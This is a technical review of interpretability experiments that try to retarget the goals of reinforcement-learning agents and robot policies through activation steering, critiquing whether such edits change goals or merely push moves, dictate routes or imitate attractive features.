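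Two years later, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of steering methods, said the study found a vector that "successfully steers the goal pursued" by the maze policy, and called this promising for altering the goals of capable AI agents. The scores support only a narrower claim, that the edits made the network more likely to walk to many squares, especially those near the path it already favored. Real cheese had a larger effect.

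### Other ways to score arrival

Some experimenters look only at whether the edit changes the next move. This test needs just one run of the network per situation, and it can be strict if the situations are well chosen. Arghal and colleagues used it on their grid-walking language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They patched in activations from a version of the situation with the goal or the agent somewhere else. They used only cases where the two versions had no best moves in common and the model had chosen a best move in both before any patching, so neither a tie nor poor navigation could explain a change of move.

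Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's predicted move in 456 runs. In a control where the best move should have stayed the same, the predicted move did not change in any of 144 runs. The researchers reasonably took the control as a sign that patching does not damage the model, but an edit with no effect would also pass it. Both results are compatible with a model that keeps its goal in several layers or at several positions in the text at once, so that no single-layer patch can override the rest. They are not evidence that the model has no representation of the goal.

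Counting changed moves also ignores how much the probabilities shift. An edit that lowers the probability of the original move from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as no change, while one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 may count as a switch. A first-move score also cannot show that an edit only pushes "right", or distinguish the old target from the new one when both lie in the same direction.

Counting arrivals within a step limit is closer to what most people mean by reaching a target, and it works with any network, including one with memory. The result depends on the limit: the wandering network in the ten-step corridor arrives 1.3% of the time within ten steps, and nearly always within several hundred. A generous limit also gives aimless movement a high score, especially in small mazes. One can base the limit on how long the unedited network takes to reach real cheese at the same target, and apply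 it to the random control too. The experimenter must also say whether passing through the target counts, because a network may cross it on the way to the corner.

The product inside the formula, before taking the root, is the probability of the whole direct walk. It shrinks with every extra step, so it is useful only for comparing edits on the same path. A walk with a single pause also counts as a failure.

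For a network without memory, calculating the chance of reaching the target is better than estimating it by sampling. In a given maze with a given edit, the probability of moving from each square to each neighbor is fixed. The experimenter runs the edited network once for every open square, puts these probabilities in a table, and uses it to calculate the exact chance of having reached the target after any number of steps. A commenter under the Mini and colleagues post suggested a related calculation, the share of time the policy would spend at each square in the long run. The commenter worried that an average over all squares would let many small changes in unimportant places hide an important one. Weighting each square by how often the network visits it would reduce that problem.

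When only a few trials are practical, the choice of test cases matters more than the scoring formula. In *Editing the Goal* (2026), researchers studied π0.5, a policy that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. They edited the activations at the word that names the goal, without changing the instruction's text, and repeated the edit every time the robot consulted the policy. They tested it in four scenes where changing the instruction itself had redirected the robot in five runs out of five, so a failure after the edit is unlikely to mean that the robot could not do the other task. Five runs is a small sample, though. A scene with a true success rate of 55% would still give five out of five about one time in twenty, and selecting only scenes with perfect scores favors those that succeeded by luck. Running the changed instruction again alongside the edited runs would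 give a fairer estimate of the best result the edit could achieve.

### Related experiments in other games

Later researchers have applied the approach to other games, where reaching a target can mean something quite different. The Cape Town thesis on the key-collecting agent aimed to extend the maze work to an agent with several targets, and it measured the share of runs in which the agent collected a given object first. This score cannot distinguish an agent with a new preference from one that misjudges how far the game has progressed.

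Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found something that looks similar to the cheese channels in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network has memory, and it stores its plans as activations in particular channels, again laid out like the board. A high activation at a square means that a box there will be pushed in that channel's direction. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had already described a way to edit such a plan that works on any level and can change any step.

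Setting an activation in a path channel, like setting one in channel 55, may well bring a box to the square the experimenter wanted. But an activation in a path channel specifies a push, whereas one in channel 55 marks a place, and the later layers still have to find a route there. If an experimenter set enough path-channel activations to bring a box to a new square, the arrival score could be perfect even though the experimenter had supplied the route.

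## Edits that dictate moves or a route

The simplest false success is an edit that pushes the same move everywhere. This is easiest to see in robots, because the effects become visible when the push goes on too long.

In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They started from an existing technique for finding neurons connected with particular words. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, and researchers can work out which words that direction makes more likely. They then hold the neurons connected with words such as "up" at a constant value for the whole task.

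One task was to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. Without steering, the arm moved too low and failed to place the mug correctly. With the constant edit, it rose so high that it hit the top of the microwave. An arm with the goal of getting the mug over the edge would have stopped rising once it was high enough, but the constant edit kept pushing it up because the edit did not depend on the arm's position. Across the simulated tasks, strong constant edits cut the success rate to as little as 1.8%, from about 71% without steering.

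Babu and colleagues solved this with a small feedback controller outside the model. At every step, it measures the arm's height, compares it with a chosen height, and strengthens or weakens the push. The success rate then stayed close to its unsteered level. The steered arm behaves as if it had a target height, but that target is in the controller, which the researchers wrote.

Steering could also dictate moves in a maze. Suppose a program checks at every step where the target is and adds a vector for "left", "right", "up" or "down" accordingly. The mouse would reach the target from any starting point and go around any wall the program accounted for, so it would pass most behavioral tests for a changed goal, even though the network was only following instructions one step at a time. To avoid this, the experimenter should choose the edit before the episode and keep it the same wherever the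 mouse goes. The single-activation edit in the maze study meets this condition because it holds one activation at a constant value throughout.

### How a push can look like a preference

An edit can also be mild enough to leave most of the network's behavior intact. Poupart and colleagues applied the same vector in every square of their two-route grid, yet it changed the route without making the trip much longer.

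The rise in the upper route's share from 0.43 to 0.82 is a shift of about 1.8 in the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose the vector also shifted the log-odds by 1.8 toward a wrong move in a square where the network is 99% sure of the right one. The probability of the wrong move would rise only from 1% to about 6%. A shift of this size therefore changes behavior most where the network is undecided, and elsewhere the network still usually makes the right move. If the experimenter had marked a target on the upper route and counted visits, this vector would have nearly doubled the success rate.

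The way they built the vector shows that it pushes the network toward particular moves. The usual method, subtracting one run's activations from another's, gives zero at the fork because the network has no memory and computes the same activations there whichever way it goes next. The activations differ only in later squares, where the differences reflect the result of the choice. A vector built by this subtraction left the upper route's share at 0.41, about where it had been without steering.

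Poupart and colleagues instead used the gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi(a \mid s)$, the direction in which a small change to the activations most increases the probability of move $a$ in situation $s$. Leaving out a correction for runs collected with a different policy, their vector is

$$v = \mathbb{E}\left[(G_t - b(s_t))\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $G_t$ is the reward collected from step $t$ onward and $b(s_t)$ is a baseline, such as the typical reward from that situation. Moves that led to more reward than the baseline count positively, and moves that led to less count negatively. Every term is a direction that makes one move more or less likely, so the vector is an average of pushes on moves. It worked even when they built it from just one run along each route.

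### Telling a push from a target

One check is to put the network on the other side of the target and keep the edit the same. A network that seeks the target will reverse direction to reach it, while one that the edit only pushes in a fixed direction will move away from it. If the edit is supposed to make the network seek a kind of object, such as purple keys, the experimenter can move the object instead.

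Another check is whether the edit acts equally in every square. Comparing probabilities can hide this. The edit that took "up" from 25% to 87% in an open room, by adding 3 to its score, would take it from 1% to 17% in a square where the network strongly prefers another move, and from 95% to 99.7% where it was going up anyway. These look like three different effects, but the log-odds rise by 3 each time. To compare "right" with "left", the experimenter can compute the shift

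$$\delta(s) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{edit}}(\text{right}\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{edit}}(\text{left}\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(\text{right}\mid s)}{\pi(\text{left}\mid s)}$$

in every test square, and then the share of the effect that is uniform:

$$U = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_s \delta(s)\right)^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_s \delta(s)^2}.$$

In a corridor with the target in the middle and four open squares on each side, an edit that adds 3 toward "right" everywhere gives $U = 1$. An edit that adds 3 toward the target from either side gives $U = 0$, because the shifts cancel. The test squares must be balanced in this way, because if the target were to the right of all of them, even a real change of goal could give a $U$ near 1. Marking the shifts on a map of the maze also helps. For example, a map would show that an edit adds 3 toward "right" in only two of the eight squares and does nothing in the other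 six, while its $U$ of 0.25 alone might look like a partial success.

The edit's distance from the output also matters. In many networks, the last step multiplies the final hidden layer by a matrix $W$ and adds constants $b$ to get a score for each move, $z(s) = W h(s) + b$. Adding a steering vector to that layer gives

$$z_{\text{edit}}(s) = W(h(s) + \alpha v) + b = z(s) + \alpha W v.$$

The added part, $\alpha W v$, doesn't depend on the situation, so any fixed vector added to the whole of this layer pushes toward the same moves everywhere, whatever the experimenter intended it to represent. An earlier edit can have different effects in different squares, because the later layers combine it with activations that depend on the square. The fewer layers remain after the edit, the less computation is left to turn a target into a route.

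An edit that strengthens a reaction the network already has can pass the first two checks. Suppose a network has learned to step onto any adjacent coin, and the edit makes this more likely. The edited network turns left for a coin on its left and right for a coin on its right, so the edit's effect reverses when the coin moves to the other side, and it varies across squares. But the edit has no effect when the coin is several rooms away, or when reaching it means first moving away from it. The experimenter therefore needs some layouts where the target is far away and the route to it starts by leading away from it.

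### Writing a route into a Sokoban agent

Sokoban players can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had no built-in planner and had learned the game from 250 million moves of practice. The network has three layers with memory and runs through them all three times before each move. Each layer is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares.

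The researchers trained linear probes to predict two things from a square's 32 activations: the direction in which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe chose from up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on the rest of the game, so a probe that does well must be reading information about what the agent will do. For each answer $k$, the probe computes a score $w_k \cdot g$ from the square's activations $g$. Each probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a plan itself. The probes did far better than ones given the game's description of the same square. Adding the neighboring squares' activations barely helped, so the network stores this information at the square it concerns.

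Put together across the board, the probes' answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. To find out whether the agent acts on these routes, Bush and colleagues added a probe's own vector to the activations at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

This raises the probe's score for answer $k$ by the squared length of $w_k$. If the later computation reads the square much as the probe does, the agent should act as if $k$ were part of its plan.

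They tested this on hand-made levels with a short route and a long one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent must walk to the part of the board that holds the boxes and targets. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target along either route. They designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each level by rotation and reflection, giving 200 of each type. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route.

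At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector to the square at the start of the long route, until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. For comparison, they used vectors from randomly initialized probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over five probes, of the percentage of levels that the agent solved by the long route.

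| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level. In every success, the edited agent put all the boxes on targets, as it would have without the edit, but took a longer route. The edit marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent along the long one, without adding a new destination. The results support Bush and colleagues' claim that the network forms plans and acts on them. Bush and colleagues didn't claim to have changed the network's goal, so citing the 98.8% as successful retargeting is a misreading.

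Experiments in Sokoban could hardly have shown a changed goal anyway, because the game rewards the agent for getting all the boxes onto targets and offers no other objective to switch to. Bush's later blog post, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, describes retargeting as infeasible in this environment.

### Why the random vectors varied so much

The random vectors sent the agent along the long route in about 30% of Agent-Shortcut levels on average, but the standard deviations are as large as the averages, so some random vectors worked well and others hardly at all. For success rates between 0 and 100, the mean $\mu$, the highest value $M$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ must satisfy $\sigma^2 \le \mu(M - \mu)$. In layer 3, with a mean of 27.8 and a standard deviation of 37.9, the best of the five random probes must have succeeded in at least 69% of levels, and the other four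 averaged less than 18%. (If the researchers divided by five rather than four when computing the standard deviation, the minimum for the best probe is 79%.)

Testing on 200 levels does not reduce this spread, because the experimenters reused each random probe's vectors on every level, so there were only five independent draws of a random direction. The spread among the trained probes is tiny, probably because five probes that learn the same labels from the same data end up with similar vectors. This small spread is little evidence that the result would hold on other levels, and the 200 levels come from only 25 designs.

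Random vectors may work because the experimenters still choose where to put them. A random vector on every square of the short route could disturb the network's representation of that route enough that the network takes the long one. The location of the edit already gives some information about which route to avoid, so only the effect beyond that can be attributed to the trained vectors.

The Box-Shortcut result in layer 3 is the most convincing, because the trained vectors succeeded in 80.6% of levels and the random ones in 4.1%. The one in layer 1 is the least convincing, with 56.2% for the trained vectors and 31.5% for the random ones. A stronger test would use perhaps a hundred random vectors and report how many did as well as the trained ones.

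In the same study, the researchers also varied the edit. Adding the vectors too weakly had little effect, and adding them too strongly lowered the success rate, which they attributed to activations outside the normal range. Marking more squares along the long route helped weak edits and hurt strong ones. Leaving out the "never" vectors reduced success in both types of level, but much more in Agent-Shortcut levels. The edit seems to redirect the agent mainly by making the short route unavailable, much as a wall would. An agent whose goal has not changed would be expected to go around a wall to reach the same boxes.

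In another set of 200 levels, the agent starts one square away from a box at the entrance to a corridor. There is a target in the entrance, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target permanently blocks the corridor. Without an edit, the agent solved none of these levels, although it solved most of them when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first. Adding vectors that marked the entrance as a square to walk through, or the box as one to push aside, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. Editing the plan made the agent better at reaching its original goal.

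### What happens when the edit stops

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* tested similar probes on another network of the same design, in difficult levels rather than hand-made ones. Its researchers reported that simply adding the probe's vector was not enough there. They used a more precise edit, which changes the activations $h$ just enough for the probe's score to reach a chosen value $\alpha$:

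$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p),$$

where $p$ is the probe's vector for the wanted direction. They also set the scores for the other answers to zero.

With this edit, the box probe changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, and the agent probe in 7.1%. Some failures happened because the agent wouldn't push a box into a position where the box would be permanently stuck. When the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting a box stuck, the figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7%. The agent's resistance to such pushes is another sign that the edit did not change its goal.

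The weak result for the agent probe seems to conflict with the 90% or more that Bush and colleagues found for the agent's route. The difference may depend on whether the agent is pushing a box. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the channels that represent the agent's movement affect its actions only when it isn't pushing one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the edited part of the trip is a walk to the boxes, whereas the tests in difficult levels included many steps where the agent was pushing a box.

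The 2024 study also used hand-made levels to look at what happens after an edit. In one level, the agent had two equally good paths. Without an edit, it took three steps to the right, turned back and went left. Editing the first step made it commit to one path. In a nearly empty level, the researchers edited the direction of the box for four steps, and the agent followed the detour they had planned. When they stopped editing on the fifth step, the agent planned a shorter path and left the detour unfinished.

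The researchers reported that in most cases where they stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent returned to a better way of solving the same level. The edited plan could have persisted, because the network has memory. The published evidence is a few examples without a count, so it shows that the return happens but not how often.

### How the network builds its routes

Taufeeque and colleagues later worked out much of the mechanism behind these plans. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, which hold its plans. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

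The network starts a route at both ends. One set of filters activates path channels next to each box and each target. Other filters then extend these pieces one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target, with a preference for continuing straight. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along the route and erase it, so that another route can replace it. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins. Changing the negative activations at a wall to positive made the network try to plan straight through the wall.

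In one experiment, a box had a 13-square route and a 7-square route to the same target. The researchers initialized the network's memory with both routes partly drawn, each two squares short of completion, and the network chose the 13-square route. When the long route had three squares left and the short one had two, it chose the short one. The network tends to choose the route closer to completion, which in ordinary levels is usually the shorter one.

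This would explain why the Shortcut edits worked. The "never" vectors hold back the short route, and the direction vector gives the long one a head start. In every version, the network still connects a box to a target.

Taufeeque and colleagues consider the network an example of a system that learned to run its own optimization process, a possibility raised in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They describe the path channels as a kind of learned value function, which differs from the training reward because it doesn't track the small penalty for each step. The 2024 study had concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare alternative plans before choosing one. The later finding that two routes compete in the same channels counts against that conclusion. Even if the network pursues its own objective, an edit to its path channels changes only how it solves the problem.

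The same research shows why distance from the output matters. After the network plans the box's route, it copies the plan into the channels for the agent's movement. Another group of channels picks out the agent's next move, and a last group spreads that move across the whole board for the final layers to read. The researchers edited each group in 10,000 situations and measured how often the edits made the agent take a different action.

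| Edited channels | What they hold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | The boxes' planned routes | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | The agent's planned route | 53.2% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | The agent's next move | 98.9% |
| Next action, across the board | The agent's next move | 99.7% |

The edits that worked almost every time were those nearest the output, where the channels hold only the next move. These edits are also the least informative about the network's plans or goals. An experimenter who chooses where to edit by success rate alone will tend to choose these channels.

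### Looking for goals in a Craftax agent

After the Sokoban work, Bush looked for a network in which retargeting might be possible. The agent in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* is a transformer trained for a billion steps on Craftax. Craftax has no single end point, and many of its tasks require completing others first. The tasks also share skills such as fighting and navigation. Bush thought these features might encourage long-range reasoning that the agent could use for different goals.

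His probes for the agent's next achievement, item or interaction were accurate, but comparison probes trained on the raw observation were equally accurate. The next step is often clear from the current surroundings and inventory. Steering with the vectors from his probes failed.

Bush concluded from this that the agent doesn't linearly represent the goals he tested, but the comparison supports a weaker conclusion. If the observation already determines the next task, a network that worked out its goal from the observation and stored it would produce the same result, because the stored goal wouldn't improve on predictions made from the observation. The failed steering adds only a little evidence, since the agent may not use the probes' vectors at all. A better test would use situations where the observation doesn't determine the next task, such as when wood and stone are equally close and equally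 needed. If probes on the activations then predicted the agent's choice better than probes on the observation, the activations would contain something like a goal.

Grafting weights from retrained copies into the original agent worked much better, even when Bush replaced only 0.01% to 1% of the agent's weights. He trained the copies for 50 million more steps on 12 altered rewards, with a penalty that kept the weights close to their original values. The rewards were for killing one of four kinds of creature, making torches or arrows, gathering one of four materials, or placing stone on water or lava.

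When Bush repeated the training for one reward with five different random seeds, many of the same weights changed most each time, though almost no overlap would be expected by chance. Training on related tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, also changed many of the same weights. When he grafted the weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

Bush considered the results inconclusive about whether the agent has editable goals. He favors the interpretation that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, which grafting can strengthen, but no long-range reasoning that can be aimed at a new target. Most of the altered rewards were for things that the ordinary game already rewards the first time they happen, and the rest were for actions that help the agent get around. The experiment therefore didn't test a goal foreign to the agent's training.

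The total reward can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that it will rise. Gathering coal requires a stone pickaxe, which the original agent probably makes anyway, so a stronger tendency to mine any coal in view would earn more reward without planning. Even placing stone on lava, which requires collecting stone and then walking to the lava, could come from one habit of collecting stone and another of placing it when lava is near.

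A test could separate the two by making the habits useless. The experimenter would start the coal-gathering agent without a pickaxe and with no coal in view, and offer it an easier task that the ordinary game rewards. An agent that reasons toward coal should skip the easier task, collect the materials for a pickaxe and look for coal, sooner and more directly than the original agent would. An agent with stronger reflexes should follow its usual routine and mine coal only when it comes across some.

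## Edits that imitate something the network is drawn to

An edit that makes the network detect cheese on an empty square produces a false success that is harder to catch than a repeated push, because the edited network can still get around walls and reach the square from any starting point. In a cruder version, the network plans no path and just moves toward something attractive in view, reaching it only when the maze layout allows.

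### The cheese vector

Mini and colleagues made their first working edit by isolating what cheese adds to the network's activations. They ran the network on two copies of a maze, one with cheese and one without, with the mouse on its starting square in both. At the layer halfway through the network, they subtracted the activations without cheese from those with cheese to get that maze's cheese vector. Subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time and head for the top-right region.

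This can look like a trick of arithmetic. Subtract from the activations whatever the cheese added, and the activations without cheese remain. But that holds only on the starting square, where the researchers computed the vector. Write $h(c,x)$ for the activations with cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $x$, and $h(\varnothing,x)$ for the activations without cheese. The cheese adds $\Delta(x) = h(c,x) - h(\varnothing,x)$, and the cheese vector is $\Delta(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the starting square. The edited activations are then

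$$h(c,x) - \Delta(x_0) = h(\varnothing,x) + \left[\Delta(x) - \Delta(x_0)\right].$$

The term in brackets is zero on the starting square. Elsewhere, it measures how much the cheese's contribution depends on where the mouse is. If it were zero everywhere, subtracting the vector would be the same as removing the cheese from the image.

This is essentially true at the input, where the activations are just pixels, because the cheese looks the same wherever the mouse stands. A commenter under the post expected it to stay true in later layers for as long as the network is mostly decoding the image, and suggested repeating the subtraction layer by layer, since the layer where it stops working should be where the network starts to plan. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, had tried every available layer, but only to pick one where the effect looked interesting.

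Mini and colleagues show two mazes in which the edited network behaved like the unedited network with no cheese in the maze, and a third in which the two clearly differed. They concluded that hiding the cheese is a good approximation of what the subtraction does but doesn't capture all of its effect. At the decision squares of 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the probability of moving toward the cheese. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the policy somewhat incoherent, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the reduction.

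The vector also depends on where the cheese is. One maze's vector worked in a second maze with the cheese in the same place, and did nothing in a third. The team had the impression that a vector transfers only if the cheese is within about two tiles of its original position. This is the best evidence about what the edit changes, because a vector that made the mouse less interested in cheese should work wherever the cheese is, while one that blanks out a spot in the picture should work only near that spot.

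Adding the vector, rather than subtracting it, had no effect on cheese-seeking. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, proposed that adding it acts as a signal that there is "super duper definitely cheese here", which changes nothing if the network already registers the cheese. However, Turner found that adding the vector increased cheese-seeking in one maze for a network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 6 × 6 squares. That network may register the cheese less strongly without the vector, but one maze is too little evidence to tell.

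The failed additions also did not test the vector in a maze with no cheese. If it were added there, the edited network would have to act on the starting square exactly as if the cheese were present, by the same arithmetic as before. Its behavior on other squares would show whether the vector can be used to make the network seek cheese that isn't there, as well as to make it ignore cheese.

### The top-right vector

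Turner looked for another vector to see whether the cheese vector was a one-off. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more strongly attracted to the top right when it can reach the extreme corner of the grid. Turner therefore took a maze, made a copy with an open path to that corner, and subtracted the network's activations on the original from those on the copy. Adding this top-right vector in the original maze sent the mouse to the extreme corner instead of settling some way below it. Subtracting the vector had almost no effect. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

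Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a priority for going to the corner, and that the vector raises that priority. A simpler explanation is that the vector imitates the sight of an open path. The two mazes used to compute the vector differ only in that path, and the unedited network already responds to a real one.

One result favors the simpler explanation, that the vector imitates a feature at a fixed place in the picture. When Turner took the vector from a small maze and added it in a large one, the mouse went competently to the middle of the large maze. Small mazes are padded to fill the same grid, so a small maze's top-right corner is closer to the middle of the grid. If the vector had raised the priority of "the corner of this maze", the mouse should have gone to the large maze's own corner, whereas an imitated feature would stay where it was in the picture. This is a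 single example, though, and other transfers worked well.

The two vectors have opposite asymmetries, which puzzled Turner. The cheese vector works only when subtracted, and the top-right vector works only when added. This makes sense if both vectors represent things the network can detect in the image. The maze already had cheese but no open path to the corner, so only removing the cheese or adding the path could change anything. If the vectors instead set how strongly the network pursues something, they should work in both directions. An experimenter could test this explanation by subtracting the top-right vector in mazes that do have an open path to the corner, where subtraction should work.

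### Path distance and straight-line distance

Whether the network plans a path to the cheese or drifts toward it on sight affects how to read all of these edits. Mini and colleagues looked for an answer in the unedited network's choices at decision squares. Their regression, with its accuracy of 82.4% against 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse gets the cheese, used these distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square of the maze
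- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when the path to it had more steps or when the straight-line distance was larger. Straight-line distance helped the prediction even after accounting for the number of steps. An agent that plans a path and prefers to be rewarded sooner should care only about the number of steps, because the mouse can't walk through walls. The researchers concluded that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it.

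This is the least secure part of the regression. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, and a commenter on the first post warned that even the sign of an effect can mislead when variables are correlated. That post also included a fourth distance, and the team later judged the unexpected sign of its effect to be an artifact. The team then repeated the regression with 2,000 random splits of the data and on 200 random subsets of the variables, and the effects of the two distances to the cheese kept their signs. But in a second set of 10,000 runs, the straight-line distance to the cheese did not help in some of the regressions.

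The evidence that straight-line distance matters is also mixed in other networks. In 13 networks trained with the cheese in different-sized regions, more steps to the cheese always made the mouse less likely to get it. Straight-line distance had no effect in three of them and the opposite effect in one. Each regression used only about 550 mazes, so some of this variation is probably noise.

Leaving the straight-line distance to the cheese out of the main regression lowers accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%, a difference of about 37 of the 5,239 runs. Leaving out the number of steps lowers it to 81.9%. These small drops don't show that either variable is unimportant, because each can stand in for the other. A pair of edited mazes gives separate evidence that the number of steps matters. A longer path made the mouse far less likely to go for the cheese, although the straight-line distances stayed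 the same. The researchers say they are confident about the number of steps and more cautious about the straight-line distance, though they suspect that both matter.

The distance from the cheese to the corner is much more important, since accuracy falls to 75.9% without it. In one example from the team's post, the mouse makes a four-square detour for the cheese. In another, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it won't make a two-square detour. A false cheese should also attract the mouse less when it is farther from the corner.

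A late channel described in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* also suggests how a network could drift toward cheese without planning. The channel's total activation indicates whether the cheese is up from the mouse. In mazes like those used in training, a total above 30 meant that it almost certainly was, but in other mazes the total was much less reliable. Such a cue gives only the cheese's direction, but an edit that triggers it would look like a pull toward the cheese.

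### Belief or motivation

The original post described channel 55, the channel used in the single-activation edit, as part of the network's cheese-seeking motivation. A commenter questioned this, arguing that moving the cheese should change the agent's model of where the cheese is, so the channel is at least as likely to encode a belief as a motivation.

Turner answered that changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location is part of changing its motivation. Turner used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to some area of the maze, an area that moves with the cheese if there is any. Turner added that any motivation must eventually reduce to simple operations that don't look like motivation, so it is not surprising to find a channel that seems only to encode the cheese's location.

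The commenter accepted that motivation reduces to simple operations and that editing beliefs can redirect behavior, but objected that belief edits would not give "scalable control". In the commenter's view, if an agent is smart enough to make complicated plans, no one can reliably work out which false belief would produce a given behavior, such as petting all the cats in the environment. That kind of control would require access to the agent's values, if it has any such part. Turner agreed, and said the project aimed to understand how training builds motivations, not to control agents this way.

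The evidence strongly supports the commenter's view of what the channel carries. Patching the cheese-tracking channels changes behavior much more often when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze, and the cheese vector works only near the spot where it was computed. Turner's definition is consistent with this evidence, but it is too broad for judging a retargeting experiment. By this definition, moving the real cheese would retarget the network's motivation, because it also changes which part of the maze attracts the agent.

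Turner's side has some evidence that belief and motivation are hard to separate in this network. Setting an activation in channel 88 had nearly the same effect as in channel 55, but setting one in channel 42 had a very different effect that seemed confined to certain parts of the maze. Another reply under the post gave this as the main reason for talking about motivation, because each channel seems to start a slightly different computation that favors going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. If the network kept one record of the cheese's location for a single planner, we would expect edits to any copy of it to have similar effects. The network may instead have several reactions to cheese, each with its own partial record. Editing one of these channels would still leave the mouse reacting to cheese.

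Experiments on the maze network can't test the commenter's claim about scalable control, because the network makes no complicated plans. Still, the claim is plausible even for a mouse. A false cheese can bring the mouse to one square, but to make it visit every dead end once and then stop, an experimenter would have to keep moving the false cheese, in effect dictating the route.

In some agents, the distinction between the two kinds of edit is clear from the mathematics. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, analyzed an algorithm that trains an agent to reach a single goal state $g$ without any external reward. The agent learns a vector $\psi(s)$ for each state $s$. Under an assumption about how training aligns these vectors, they proved that the agent acts to maximize

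$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\psi(s_t)^\top\psi(g)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. In effect, the agent earns an internal reward for being in states whose vectors resemble the goal's. The theory predicts that it will head for goal-like regions even when they are far from the goal, and avoid regions unlike the goal even when they are close to it. The researchers report that their experiments confirmed this.

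An experimenter could send such an agent to B by replacing $\psi(g)$ with $\psi(B)$, which changes the goal. The experimenter could instead make $\psi(B)$ resemble $\psi(g)$ and let further training carry the change into the agent's choices. This makes B look like the goal but leaves the goal unchanged. With either edit, the agent would go to B if nothing else attracted it. But the original goal state would still attract the agent after the second edit, whereas after the first it would do so only if it resembled B.

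### How training history decides what attracts an agent

To recognize an imitation, an experimenter needs to know what the unedited network is drawn to, which may be more than its latest training goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in maze agents with known training histories. They trained agents to reach an object of a given color and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a different object. They tested the agents in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, if either. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colors or shapes that no agent had trained on.

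The agents' choices were fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the agent's chance of preferring one object to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time. Shape generally mattered more than color. Features from the first stage stayed attractive after the second, even if the second goal lacked them. A feature that appeared in both stages became more attractive, and limited how attractive the new goal's other feature became.

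Brown and Young also fitted a small model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone. Each object has a list of features $\phi$, and its value to the agent is $V(\phi) = \phi^\top S w$. The matrix $S$ describes how easily the network learns about each feature, and is the same for all agents. The list $w$ changes with training. Training on a goal with features $\phi_g$, without a second object in the maze, changes $w$ to approximately

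$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g^\top S w}{\lVert S^\top \phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^\top\phi_g,$$

which is the smallest change that raises the goal's value to $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a fitted constant. Objects that share features with the goal gain value too, especially if those features are easy to learn.

With the fitted numbers, an agent trained only on red crosses should choose a blue cross over a red ring about 87% of the time. Each object shares one feature with the training goal, but the network learns the cross shape much more readily than the color red.

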